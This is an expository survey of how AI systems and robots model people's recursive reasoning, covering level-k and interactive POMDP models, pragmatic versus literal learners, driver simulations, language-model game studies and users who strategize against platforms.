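The simplest way to model a person who is modelling the system is to stop after a fixed number of layers of simulation. In the method that *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes, agent A predicts what agent B will do by simulating B's decision, which requires simulating what B expects A to do. At the chosen depth, a fixed guess, such as equal probabilities for every action, replaces the next simulation. A then works back up through the layers, calculating at each one the best response to the prediction from the layer below.

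The best-known general framework for this is the interactive POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world, and that updates the probabilities it assigns to possible states as it makes new observations. The interactive version includes the other agent's way of thinking in the unknown state. Agent A therefore assigns probabilities to several possible versions of agent B, each with its own beliefs about the world and about A. This nesting ends at an ordinary POMDP, in which the other agent's actions are treated as noise.

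The computation needed grows quickly with each layer. If A considers ten versions of B, each of which considers ten versions of A, there are 100 problems to solve two layers down and 1,000 at the next. Each problem may also involve planning many moves ahead. Albrecht and Stone describe several ways to reduce the work, such as grouping versions that would behave the same. One earlier method drops branches that should make little or no difference to the final choice, so it can follow some lines of reasoning further than others.

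The framework doesn't fix the number of levels to model, so the designer has to choose. Albrecht and Stone mention two kinds of evidence that could help. Camerer and colleagues estimated that people reason 1.5 steps deep on average, although their estimates for individual groups and games varied widely. De Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents play each other at negotiation and repeated rock-paper-scissors, and found no significant benefit from reasoning deeper than level 2. Those agents played only each other, so the result may not hold against people.

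Models of human drivers give a clearer example of a limit taken from psychology. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, wanted simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. Their level-0 driver follows a simple rule, such as braking hard when the car in front is close and getting closer. They trained a level-1 driver on a simulated five-lane road with up to 125 level-0 drivers. It learned by trial and error to go fast without crashing, following too closely or making unnecessary manoeuvres. They then trained a level-2 driver in traffic made up of level-1 drivers, and a level-3 driver in traffic made up of level-2 drivers.

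The researchers stopped at level 3 because people in some experiments had reasoned no further, though the researchers noted that this may depend on the game. They didn't give computing demands as the reason, and each level took about 20 hours to train on a single computer with an ordinary graphics card.

Albaba and Yildiz compared their best models with recordings of about 4,000 drivers on two American highways. For each situation that a driver had met at least three times, they counted a success if a statistical test couldn't distinguish the driver's choices from the model's. The success rate was 77% on one highway and 72% on the other, compared with 34% and 15% for a model that chose at random. With as few as three observations, such a test often misses real differences. Since the only comparison was with random driving, the results also can't show whether drivers need three levels of reasoning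 or just one.

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, tested 25 models on nearly 44,000 decisions by 3,913 road users at a busy city intersection. A Nash equilibrium model with random errors fit the decisions best, ahead of the level-k models with errors. So an equilibrium can describe people better than a limited depth of reasoning does, at least in a familiar activity. Drivers may have learned from experience what others usually do, much as players in the guessing game moved toward equilibrium over several rounds.

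### Solving for a fixed point

Fisac and colleagues also use a fixed point, but they let the person make mistakes. In their model, she can see the machine's action before choosing her own, and she knows what the machine currently believes about her goal. If b(θ) is the probability the machine gives to goal θ, and b′(θ) is that probability after her action, then

P(a_H | θ) ∝ e^(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R, θ))

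b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | θ) · b(θ)

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R, θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R, θ) + γ · (expected Q at the next step, when the machine believes b′)

In the first equation, the person tends to choose actions that lead to good results. In the second, the machine updates its belief on the assumption that she chooses this way. In the third, the value of her action depends on what the machine will believe afterwards. Each equation depends on another, so all three must be solved together. Fisac and colleagues do this by working backward from the end of the task. The machine always takes the action with the highest expected Q, given its current belief.

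In one simulated kitchen experiment, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and goes on making salad. A pragmatic robot sees the same behaviour and reasons that she would have added the spinach if she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, the simulated pairs made the right dish this often:

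| How reliably the person chooses | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

No real people took part, and every pragmatic robot worked with exactly the kind of simulated person it assumed. The table therefore shows how much two partners can gain if both reason this way, not how well the robot would do with an actual cook.

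There may also be more than one fixed point. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Each button would naturally mean its own colour, but the reverse works just as well if both partners expect it.

A simplified version of their equations shows when this happens. Suppose both objects are equally likely, and the person's payoff is the probability that the robot gives to the one she wants. Let q be the probability that the robot gives to the blue object after she presses blue, and suppose that it treats red the same way. A fixed point then has to satisfy

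q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(2q − 1)))

When β is 1, the only solution is 0.5, so the buttons mean nothing. When β is 5, there are three solutions: 0.993, where the buttons have their natural meanings; 0.5, where they mean nothing; and 0.007, where their meanings are reversed. A designer can't tell from the equation which of these a person will expect. Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to take account of the conventions that people find obvious.

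Solving for a fixed point also takes a lot of computation. It removes the endless layers of belief, but the remaining planning problem is about as hard as an ordinary POMDP, which can still be far too large to solve exactly. The table summarises where each approach ends the regress.

| Approach | Where it ends | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola and colleagues | A pragmatic learner | Less computing and less data |
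| Interactive POMDPs | A depth the designer chooses | Computing cost, with some evidence from people and artificial agents |
| Albaba and Yildiz | Level 3 | Experiments on how deeply people reason |
| Fisac and colleagues | A fixed point | Avoids the regress, with evidence from human teaching |

Albaba and Yildiz cite human psychology as a reason to stop after a few levels. Fisac and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a study by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, which they take as evidence that people are good at finding fixed points when they teach and learn. At a fixed point, another level of reasoning about each other would change nothing. The two claims can both be true, since the evidence for limits comes from games and the evidence for fixed points comes from cooperative teaching. People can also behave as they would at a fixed point without reasoning through the levels, for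 example by following a convention.

### The levels at which language models play

The designers of a language model don't set how deeply it reasons about people, so researchers have to estimate this from the model's choices. They do the same with human players, and they run into the same problems.

Kader and Lee (*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, 2025) asked six language models to play three kinds of games 100 times each. They used the cognitive hierarchy model to estimate the average number of reasoning steps, and did the same for people in earlier experiments. The first two columns below show results for versions of the guessing game. The third is for a game in which two players each try to match a multiple of the other's number, but the multiple and the range of allowed numbers differ between the players.

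| Player | Two-thirds of the average | Four-thirds of the average | Two-player game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 4.0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| People | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The models appear to reason much more deeply than people in the familiar two-thirds game, but not in versions where deeper reasoning leads to higher numbers. Kader and Lee suggest that most texts about the game describe versions where the numbers go down, so the models may have learned that pattern without being able to adapt it. In the 11–20 game, people were mostly at levels 2 and 3, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did about as well as they did.

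The zero for people in the first column should not be taken literally. It comes from Nagel's students, almost half of whom guessed near the level-1 or level-2 numbers, and its margin of error runs up to 1.1. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models adjust their level of reasoning as they play. The study used small and medium-sized versions of one older model, Qwen 2.5. The larger versions reasoned more deeply, but they did not revise their play during a game. In one game, four players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot over ten rounds. People typically start with about half of what they have and then give less and less. The models' contributions stayed steady or rose, and didn't drop even when the instructions said it was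 the last round. Teo concludes that the models recall a typical way of playing each kind of game instead of working out what the others will do.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games that models are unlikely to have seen. Different levels lead to different moves in these games, unlike in Hawk and Dove, where every odd level makes the same choice. In one game, five players sit in a ring and ask for an amount from 1 to 20. Each gets that amount, plus a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on one side, or a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the other. From level 0 to level 9, the right choices are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't get them all by subtracting the same number each time.

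Researchers tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, they told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned. In the other, the model had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The correct answer was always to play one level higher than the opponent, up to level 10. The table gives the range of scores across the four models.

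| Game | Told the opponent's depth | Shown the opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Splitting a fixed sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet had the lowest scores when told the opponent's depth, but its answers were within one level of the right one at least 91% of the time. Beyond level 4, it usually worked out each best response correctly but stopped one step too soon.

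If someone tells these models how deep to go, they can reason to a depth that hardly any person could manage unaided. They are much less reliable at judging a player's depth from their behaviour, which a system needs to do with a person it doesn't know. They had particular trouble with the simplest opponents. When the past moves came from a level-0 player, the models labelled the player correctly in their written reasoning but still played several levels too high.

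### What language models expect of people

A model that can reason deeply about other people's beliefs may still predict that people will stop after a few steps, so its own depth of reasoning doesn't show how rational it assumes they are. One way to test what it assumes is to keep the game the same and change the description of the opponents.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tested whether language models adjust to their opponents in the two-thirds game, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The model's opponents were described as humans in one version of the instructions and as other AI models in another. A player who expects people to reason less deeply should guess higher against them. The study concludes that language models treat themselves as more rational than people.

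Alekseenko and colleagues, whose 2025 study Teo describes, found that leading models guessed about 18 in beauty contests where people guessed about 37. This comparison doesn't show whether the models judge people correctly. In a large group, the best response to an average of 37 is about 25, while 18 is the best response to an average of 27. A model that guessed 18 because it expected human opponents was therefore overestimating how deeply they reason. But a model might also guess 18 because it expects opponents like itself, or because it has read that low numbers are clever.

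People's expectations of language models also matter, because a person teaching a system has to predict how it will react. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played the two-thirds game in groups of three, with ChatGPT and Claude as the other two players. They expected these opponents to be rational, but both models, which were early versions, chose 50, the average guess of a level-0 player.

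The mistake did not necessarily make them lose. If two players choose 50 and the closest number wins, any guess below 50 beats them, including 0. A similar mistake could do more harm in an assistance game. A person who overestimates the system may give a hint that is too subtle for it, and a system that assumes she understands it perfectly will then misread what she does.

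## Whether a fixed depth of one or two levels is justified

Some designers decide how deeply their systems should model people by looking at experiments on people. Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, built a planner for self-driving cars that treats other drivers as level 2 at most, and they cite studies of human players as the reason. Written out in full, the argument for doing this is:

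1. People rarely reason more than one or two levels deep about each other.
2. A system can work out what a person wants only if its model of that person is right.
3. Modelling more levels costs more and adds little.
4. Designers should therefore fix the depth at one or two levels.

The conclusion is ambiguous because a "fixed depth" can mean a maximum, with the system considering every kind of person up to that level, or a single level assumed for everyone. Even if all the premises are true, they support only a maximum. If people's levels follow the cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5, a maximum of level 2 leaves out 19% of people, but any single level is wrong for at least 66%.

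### Whether a limit from games carries over

The evidence that people stop after one or two levels comes mostly from unfamiliar games. A strict limit of level 2 would rule out teaching by example, which people do all the time, because a person teaching this way attributes one more mental state than a level-2 player does. Designers also assign different level numbers to the same learner, so two systems with very different stated limits may work in the same way.

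The depth people reach also depends on the task. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, describe research in which people reached level 3 or 4 in a number game similar to rock-paper-scissors. When the payoffs were more complicated, people sometimes struggled with second-order reasoning, though step-by-step training helped. They argue that people mostly follow habits in everyday life. For example, an office worker whose colleague asks him to open a window just opens it, and wonders what she is thinking only when he notices that she is sitting closer to it. They recommend that AI systems also rely on habits by default, and warn against overestimating a human partner.

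In some tasks, even one level may be more than is needed to explain the data. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, studied 1,678 encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles at intersections in Canada and Germany. They wrote two rules for drivers who don't reason about anyone else's plans: one driver waits if waiting is safe enough, and the other goes if going is safe enough. Between them, the two rules matched every recorded decision. The researchers could choose a different risk tolerance for each driver, so this result doesn't show that drivers never think about each other. But because the rules fit every decision, a designer couldn't use these data to show that drivers do.

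### Which mistake costs more

A system may be wrong about a person in either direction. It may read too little into the behaviour of someone who is trying to teach it, or too much into the behaviour of someone who isn't. Milli and Dragan proved that one of these combinations never has a lower payoff than the other. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person H and a learner R share. H₀ is the literal person, R₀ the literal learner, H₁ the pedagogic person and R₁ the pragmatic learner. The proof has three lines:

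- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic learner is the best response to the pedagogic person.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal learner is the best response to the literal person.

It follows that in any task where both parties want the same thing, a literal learner paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pragmatic learner paired with a literal person: U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

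The middle line depends on the assumption that a person's attempt to teach works at least as well as simply pursuing her goal. She can make many kinds of mistakes and still meet it, but the assumption fails if her demonstrations confuse the learner.

The result also compares different people, while a designer can choose only the learner. Milli and Dragan's example of the robot and the grass shows why this matters. Suppose the grass is forbidden half the time, and the robot watches one walk. Its error is the squared difference between the probability it gives to "forbidden" and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. The average errors are:

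| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.056 | 0 |

The literal learner is safer in the sense that its worst average, 0.167, is better than the pragmatic learner's. The proof guarantees this in every such task. But the pragmatic learner makes smaller errors on average if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. To choose between them, a designer still needs to know what share of people are pedagogic and how serious each mistake is.

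### Data from people who tried to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on data that Ho and colleagues had collected online from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible sets of rules. The person knew the rules, and the learner had to infer them from the route.

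Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others knew that someone would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would also earn money for that person's points. This second group more often visited several safe colours and walked in loops over safe tiles, so they changed their behaviour to teach.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better even with people who were teaching, where the pragmatic learner should have had the advantage. That difference wasn't significant, but the pragmatic learner gained nothing from expecting people to teach, even though it used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's routes best.

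The pragmatic learner did better than the literal one when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its poor performance with real people came from the way they taught. When Milli and Dragan compared how well the two models described each participant, the literal model was better for 89.7% of those who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model was better for only 70.0% of those who were. The other 30% had the same instructions and the same reward for teaching, but their routes looked more like those of people just heading for the goal.

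This mixture explains only part of the result. In a simulated group where only 70% followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed, but the pragmatic learner would still have been ahead. Real people must also have departed from the models in unidentified ways, and the literal learner was less affected by those. Milli and Dragan consider this the more compelling reason to prefer the literal learner.

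In the Twenty Questions experiment by Peltola and colleagues, a system that allowed for both honest and planned answers did better than one that took every answer literally, but this result comes from only one task.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

Giving the learner a more accurate model of people may not make it better at learning from them. Milli and Dragan tried a mixed model in which, at each step, the person was equally likely to follow the pedagogic or the literal model. It predicted the routes of people who were teaching far better than either pure model did, but a learner that used it was no better at working out the rules.

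They proved that this can happen with a small example, which is easier to follow with drinks. Suppose a person who wants tea or coffee reaches for the tea tin, the kettle or the coffee jar, and a system has seen nine cases:

| | Tin | Kettle | Jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wanted coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In both models, tea drinkers take the tin two-thirds of the time and the kettle one-third. Coffee drinkers take the jar two-thirds of the time and the kettle one-third in model A, and the reverse in model B. The nine observed choices are four times as probable under model A as under model B, so model A is the better predictor.

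Now the system has to infer the drink from the choice, and starts by treating both drinks as equally likely. Under either model, the tin can only mean tea and the jar can only mean coffee. After the kettle, model A gives each drink a probability of one-half, while model B gives coffee two-thirds. For the three kettle cases together, the probability of the correct drinks is

- (1/2)³ = 0.125 under model A
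- (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148 under model B.

The worse predictor is therefore better at inferring what people want. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 in the last line, which would reverse the result, but its own data give 2.)

Model A describes each group's habits exactly, but it loses here because the system's starting probabilities didn't reflect that coffee was twice as common as tea in the data. With the right starting probabilities, model A would win by 0.148 to 0.128. The general point still holds when both models are imperfect. If coffee drinkers use either a jar or a grinder, a model that is badly wrong about which one they prefer will predict their actions poorly but infer their drink well, because either one indicates coffee.

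A wrong model can also lead to good decisions. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car that needs to move in front of a human driver to get past two trucks. To avoid an endless regress, the robot assumes that the driver knows its plan and responds in the way that suits her best. The researchers changed the simulated driver in eight ways, for example by giving her blind spots or making her panic. A second robot, which used a neural network to learn how the driver behaves, never performed better than the first, even with much more data.

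The first robot benefited from misjudging an aggressive driver. It expected her to slow down more than she would, so it pulled in front of her, which earned more over the whole trip than the robot could predict with its short-sighted planning. Swamy and colleagues warn that such errors could do harm in other settings, and no real drivers took part. Even so, a system's model doesn't have to match the person, as long as its errors don't affect the inferences or decisions that matter.

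### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer Milli and Dragan by looking at how much control a person has over the system. In their example, a person and a robot are building a small structure. One block already stands on another, and the person will add a block, then the robot will add one. The person wants one of two shapes, and only she knows which. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

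A literal person who wants A puts her block at the side. If she wants B, both placements are equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. If the robot's starting belief in A is b, a literal learner that sees her choose the side will believe in A with probability

b / [b + ½(1 − b)] = 2b / (1 + b)

From a starting belief of 25%, this gives 40%. The robot still thinks B more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted B and added the side block. Whenever b is below one-third, a person who wants A can't get it, whatever she does. Assuming she chooses more reliably doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person can't correct it in time.

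The same ceiling appears in other tasks. Suppose k actions are best for the true goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are best for some other goal. After one action, the literal learner's belief in the true goal can't rise above mb / [mb + k(1 − b)].

A pedagogic person allows for the literal learner's occasional mistakes. If she wants B and puts her block on top, the robot is certain she wants B and will probably finish it. If she puts the block at the side instead, the robot is more likely to add another block at the side. She therefore puts her block on top when she wants B, and at the side only when she wants A. A pragmatic learner that expects this can tell which shape she wants after one move, however unlikely that shape seemed before.

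Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in one class of games, this single round of best responses reaches an equilibrium that no other pair of strategies can beat. The conditions are:

- For every goal, all the actions that a pedagogic person would choose are ones she would choose for no other goal.
- Sending the signal costs nothing. After it, the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
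- Both parties come as close as we like to choosing perfectly.

In these games, stopping after one round loses nothing, because further reasoning can't improve on a robot that already knows the goal. Finding the solution also takes little computing time, which grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of actions open to the person and the robot. Losing nothing is a better reason for stopping early than any fact about human limits, but it depends on the task. With three shapes and only two possible placements, for example, the person can't give each goal its own signal.

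The condition about near-perfect choice is also hard for the person to meet. If b is below one-third and the literal learner never makes mistakes, it completes B whatever she does, so she prefers one placement only because the learner occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. With b at 25% and the robot's precision parameter at 10, choosing the right signal is worth only about 0.04 points, and the person has to be reliable enough to act on that difference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting signals to a convention that people find obvious, and someone who knew the convention wouldn't need to notice such a small difference.

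They didn't test the robot with real people or with simulated literal ones, but we can calculate what would happen from their payoffs. Suppose 25% of people want A, and the robot starts with that belief. The table shows how often people would get the shape they want.

| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 75% | 62.5% |
| Pedagogic person | 75% | 100% |

The pragmatic learner misreads the half of literal people wanting B who happen to put their block at the side. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's ranking. But the pragmatic learner does better overall if just over a third of people are pedagogic, compared with 60% in the grass example. The 75% in the first column also doesn't show that everyone who wants B succeeds and everyone who wants A fails. With the pragmatic learner, anyone who learns the signals can get either shape.

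### What further levels add

Much of the evidence on the value of deeper reasoning comes from artificial agents, and accounts of it seem to disagree about where the benefits end. Albrecht and Stone, citing simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, put the limit at level 2. Van der Meulen and colleagues say that the benefits drop after three levels in a negotiation game called Coloured Trails, including when an agent negotiates with a person.

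The two accounts probably count levels differently. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe the third level as taking into account that your partner accounts for you accounting for them. One of those three steps is the reasoner's own thinking, so this is second-order reasoning as defined here, and both accounts then put the limit in the same place. They also describe a program that learned from records of human play and did about as well at Coloured Trails as agents that reason explicitly, at least up to the second level. In a familiar task, experience may therefore replace even useful levels of reasoning.

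In traffic, the value of another level of reasoning depends on the other drivers. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) trained simulated drivers to merge onto a busy highway, or stay on it, where a ramp joins. As in Albaba and Yildiz's study, each driver learned among drivers who reasoned one level below it. The researchers then measured how often each driver crashed in 1,050 trips through different kinds of traffic.

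| Other drivers | Level-1 driver | Level-2 driver | Level-3 driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level lower | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Same level | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| A mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% |

In mixed traffic, moving from level 1 to level 2 prevented about nine in ten crashes, but crashes rose somewhat again at level 3. The claim that deeper levels add little therefore held here only beyond level 2. The extra training time was modest. On an ordinary computer, training took about an hour and a half for level 1 and about three hours each for levels 2 and 3. Computation grows much faster with depth in interactive POMDPs.

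Sarkar and colleagues stopped at level 1, partly because studies in other fields had found diminishing returns from adding levels and partly because their equilibrium models already covered some deeper reasoning. Their level-1 driver, unlike Köprülü and Yıldız's, updates its view of the other driver as it watches. The number of levels alone is a poor predictor of how well a system will cope.

### Allowing for different people

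The crash rates are a reason not to assume that all drivers reason to the same depth. Every driver crashed less often in the traffic it expected than among drivers like itself. A designer can keep a maximum depth and still allow for drivers who reason less deeply.

Instead of assuming one fixed depth, a system can use a mixture of models. If 60% of people are pedagogic in the grass example, the literal and pragmatic learners both have an average error of 0.1. A learner that knows how many people are pedagogic becomes 83% sure that the grass is forbidden when it sees someone use the pavement, and its average error is 0.083. On average, such a learner can't do worse than either of the others if the percentage is right and everyone fits one of the two models. Milli and Dragan's participants evidently didn't all fit, which may be why a mixture failed to help in their study.

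A system can also estimate each person's level while interacting with them. Dai and colleagues' planner estimates the levels of the drivers in the one or two most relevant cars, and how reliably each driver chooses the better option. The planner is rewarded partly for reducing its uncertainty, so it may edge half a metre toward the next lane to see how the other driver reacts.

In simulations with drivers at level 1 or 2, the planner identified the level of a single driver in 85–88% of tests. Without the reward for information, it did so in about 81%. Guessing between the two levels would have been right half the time. The researchers then tested it among six cars that didn't follow any level-k model, with 50 runs for each version:

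| Planner | Average time to change lanes | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| With the reward for information | 10.2 seconds | 8% |
| Without it | 12.6 seconds | 12% |
| An existing cautious planner | 31.5 seconds | 4% |

The difference between 8% and 12% is only two runs. The planner was much faster than the cautious one but collided twice as often, so this comparison does not clearly favour modelling levels. The planner also assumes that a driver's level stays the same throughout, although people reason at different depths in different situations.

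Köprülü and Yıldız dropped this assumption and built a driver that chooses every half second whether to act like a level-1, level-2 or level-3 driver, based on the positions and speeds of the cars around it. It crashed in 1.5% of trips in mixed traffic, compared with 3.9% for the best fixed-level driver. But it had trained in mixed traffic, while each fixed-level driver had trained in traffic where all the other drivers had the same level, so part of its advantage may come from practice. It also learns which level works in each situation without estimating the levels of other drivers. Köprülü and Yıldız describe the results as more realistic, but their evidence is the lower crash rate, not a comparison with the choices of real drivers.

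Sarkar and colleagues built a planner that considers several descriptions of the other driver at once: the two simple rules, a level-1 driver and two kinds of driver who play close to an equilibrium. It drops any description that the other driver's behaviour rules out, then picks the option with the best worst-case outcome across the remaining descriptions. This is cautious, but less so than preparing for every possible move, since the planner ignores moves that fit none of them.

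The simulations covered three situations that often lead to crashes, such as turning left as the light changes to yellow. The planner generally succeeded more often than the equilibrium models and an earlier level-k model, but it performed about as well as the level-1 driver. With every model, the left turn went well mainly when the turning driver was willing to take risks. In these tests, allowing for a varied population of drivers neither helped nor hurt much compared with using a good level-1 model.

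### People who reason further than the system expects

Albrecht and Stone note that a system that simulates others to a fixed depth assumes it reasons more deeply than they do. Whatever the depth, the system therefore cannot correctly describe a person who has worked out how it reasons and acts on that knowledge.

A fixed depth may not matter much if the person and the learner want the same thing. Milli and Dragan's proof applies to any two neighbouring levels. For example, a pragmatic learner may face a person who has considered how such a learner will interpret her. If that extra step of reasoning improves her choices, their shared payoff is at least as high as it would be with an ordinary pedagogic person. In such tasks it is safer to model a person as one step too shallow than one step too deep. The proof does not cover a person two steps ahead, whose choices suit a different learner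 from the one she faces.

When a person's interests differ from the system's, she can use her better understanding against it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyses a platform that learns about its users and a user who knows how it learns. A Facebook user might ignore an interesting post because a click would bring too many similar ones. An Uber driver might cancel a badly paid ride after learning that the algorithm doesn't penalise cancellations. In a later laboratory experiment, Cen and colleagues found that more than half of users consciously adapt like this. Like the film viewer who clicks "like" on a dull film, these users only need to reason one step beyond the platform's model to mislead it.

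In Cen and colleagues' analysis, users' strategic behaviour can help a platform as long as its algorithm stays the same and its interests are close enough to the users'. But the data is a poor guide to what users would do under a different algorithm, since a user who avoids clicking under one might click freely under another. Cen and colleagues also show that giving the platform a wider range of user models can lower its payoff, because users adapt to the new system as well, so raising the maximum depth does not reliably solve the problem.

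Platforms may instead look for signals that users don't control. If people choose their "likes" strategically, a platform can measure how long they look at each post, but users who find out can change how they scroll. Cen and colleagues propose removing users' reason to strategise. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by trying to steer it and receive at least a certain average benefit. Letting users choose between algorithms or give feedback directly could help platforms meet this standard. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them reason more deeply about the teacher.

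A system can also watch for behaviour that none of its models explains. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention that a robot that sees such behaviour would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This protects a person whose behaviour looks strange to the robot, but it is less useful against someone who wants to manipulate the robot, because she can behave exactly as one of its models predicts.
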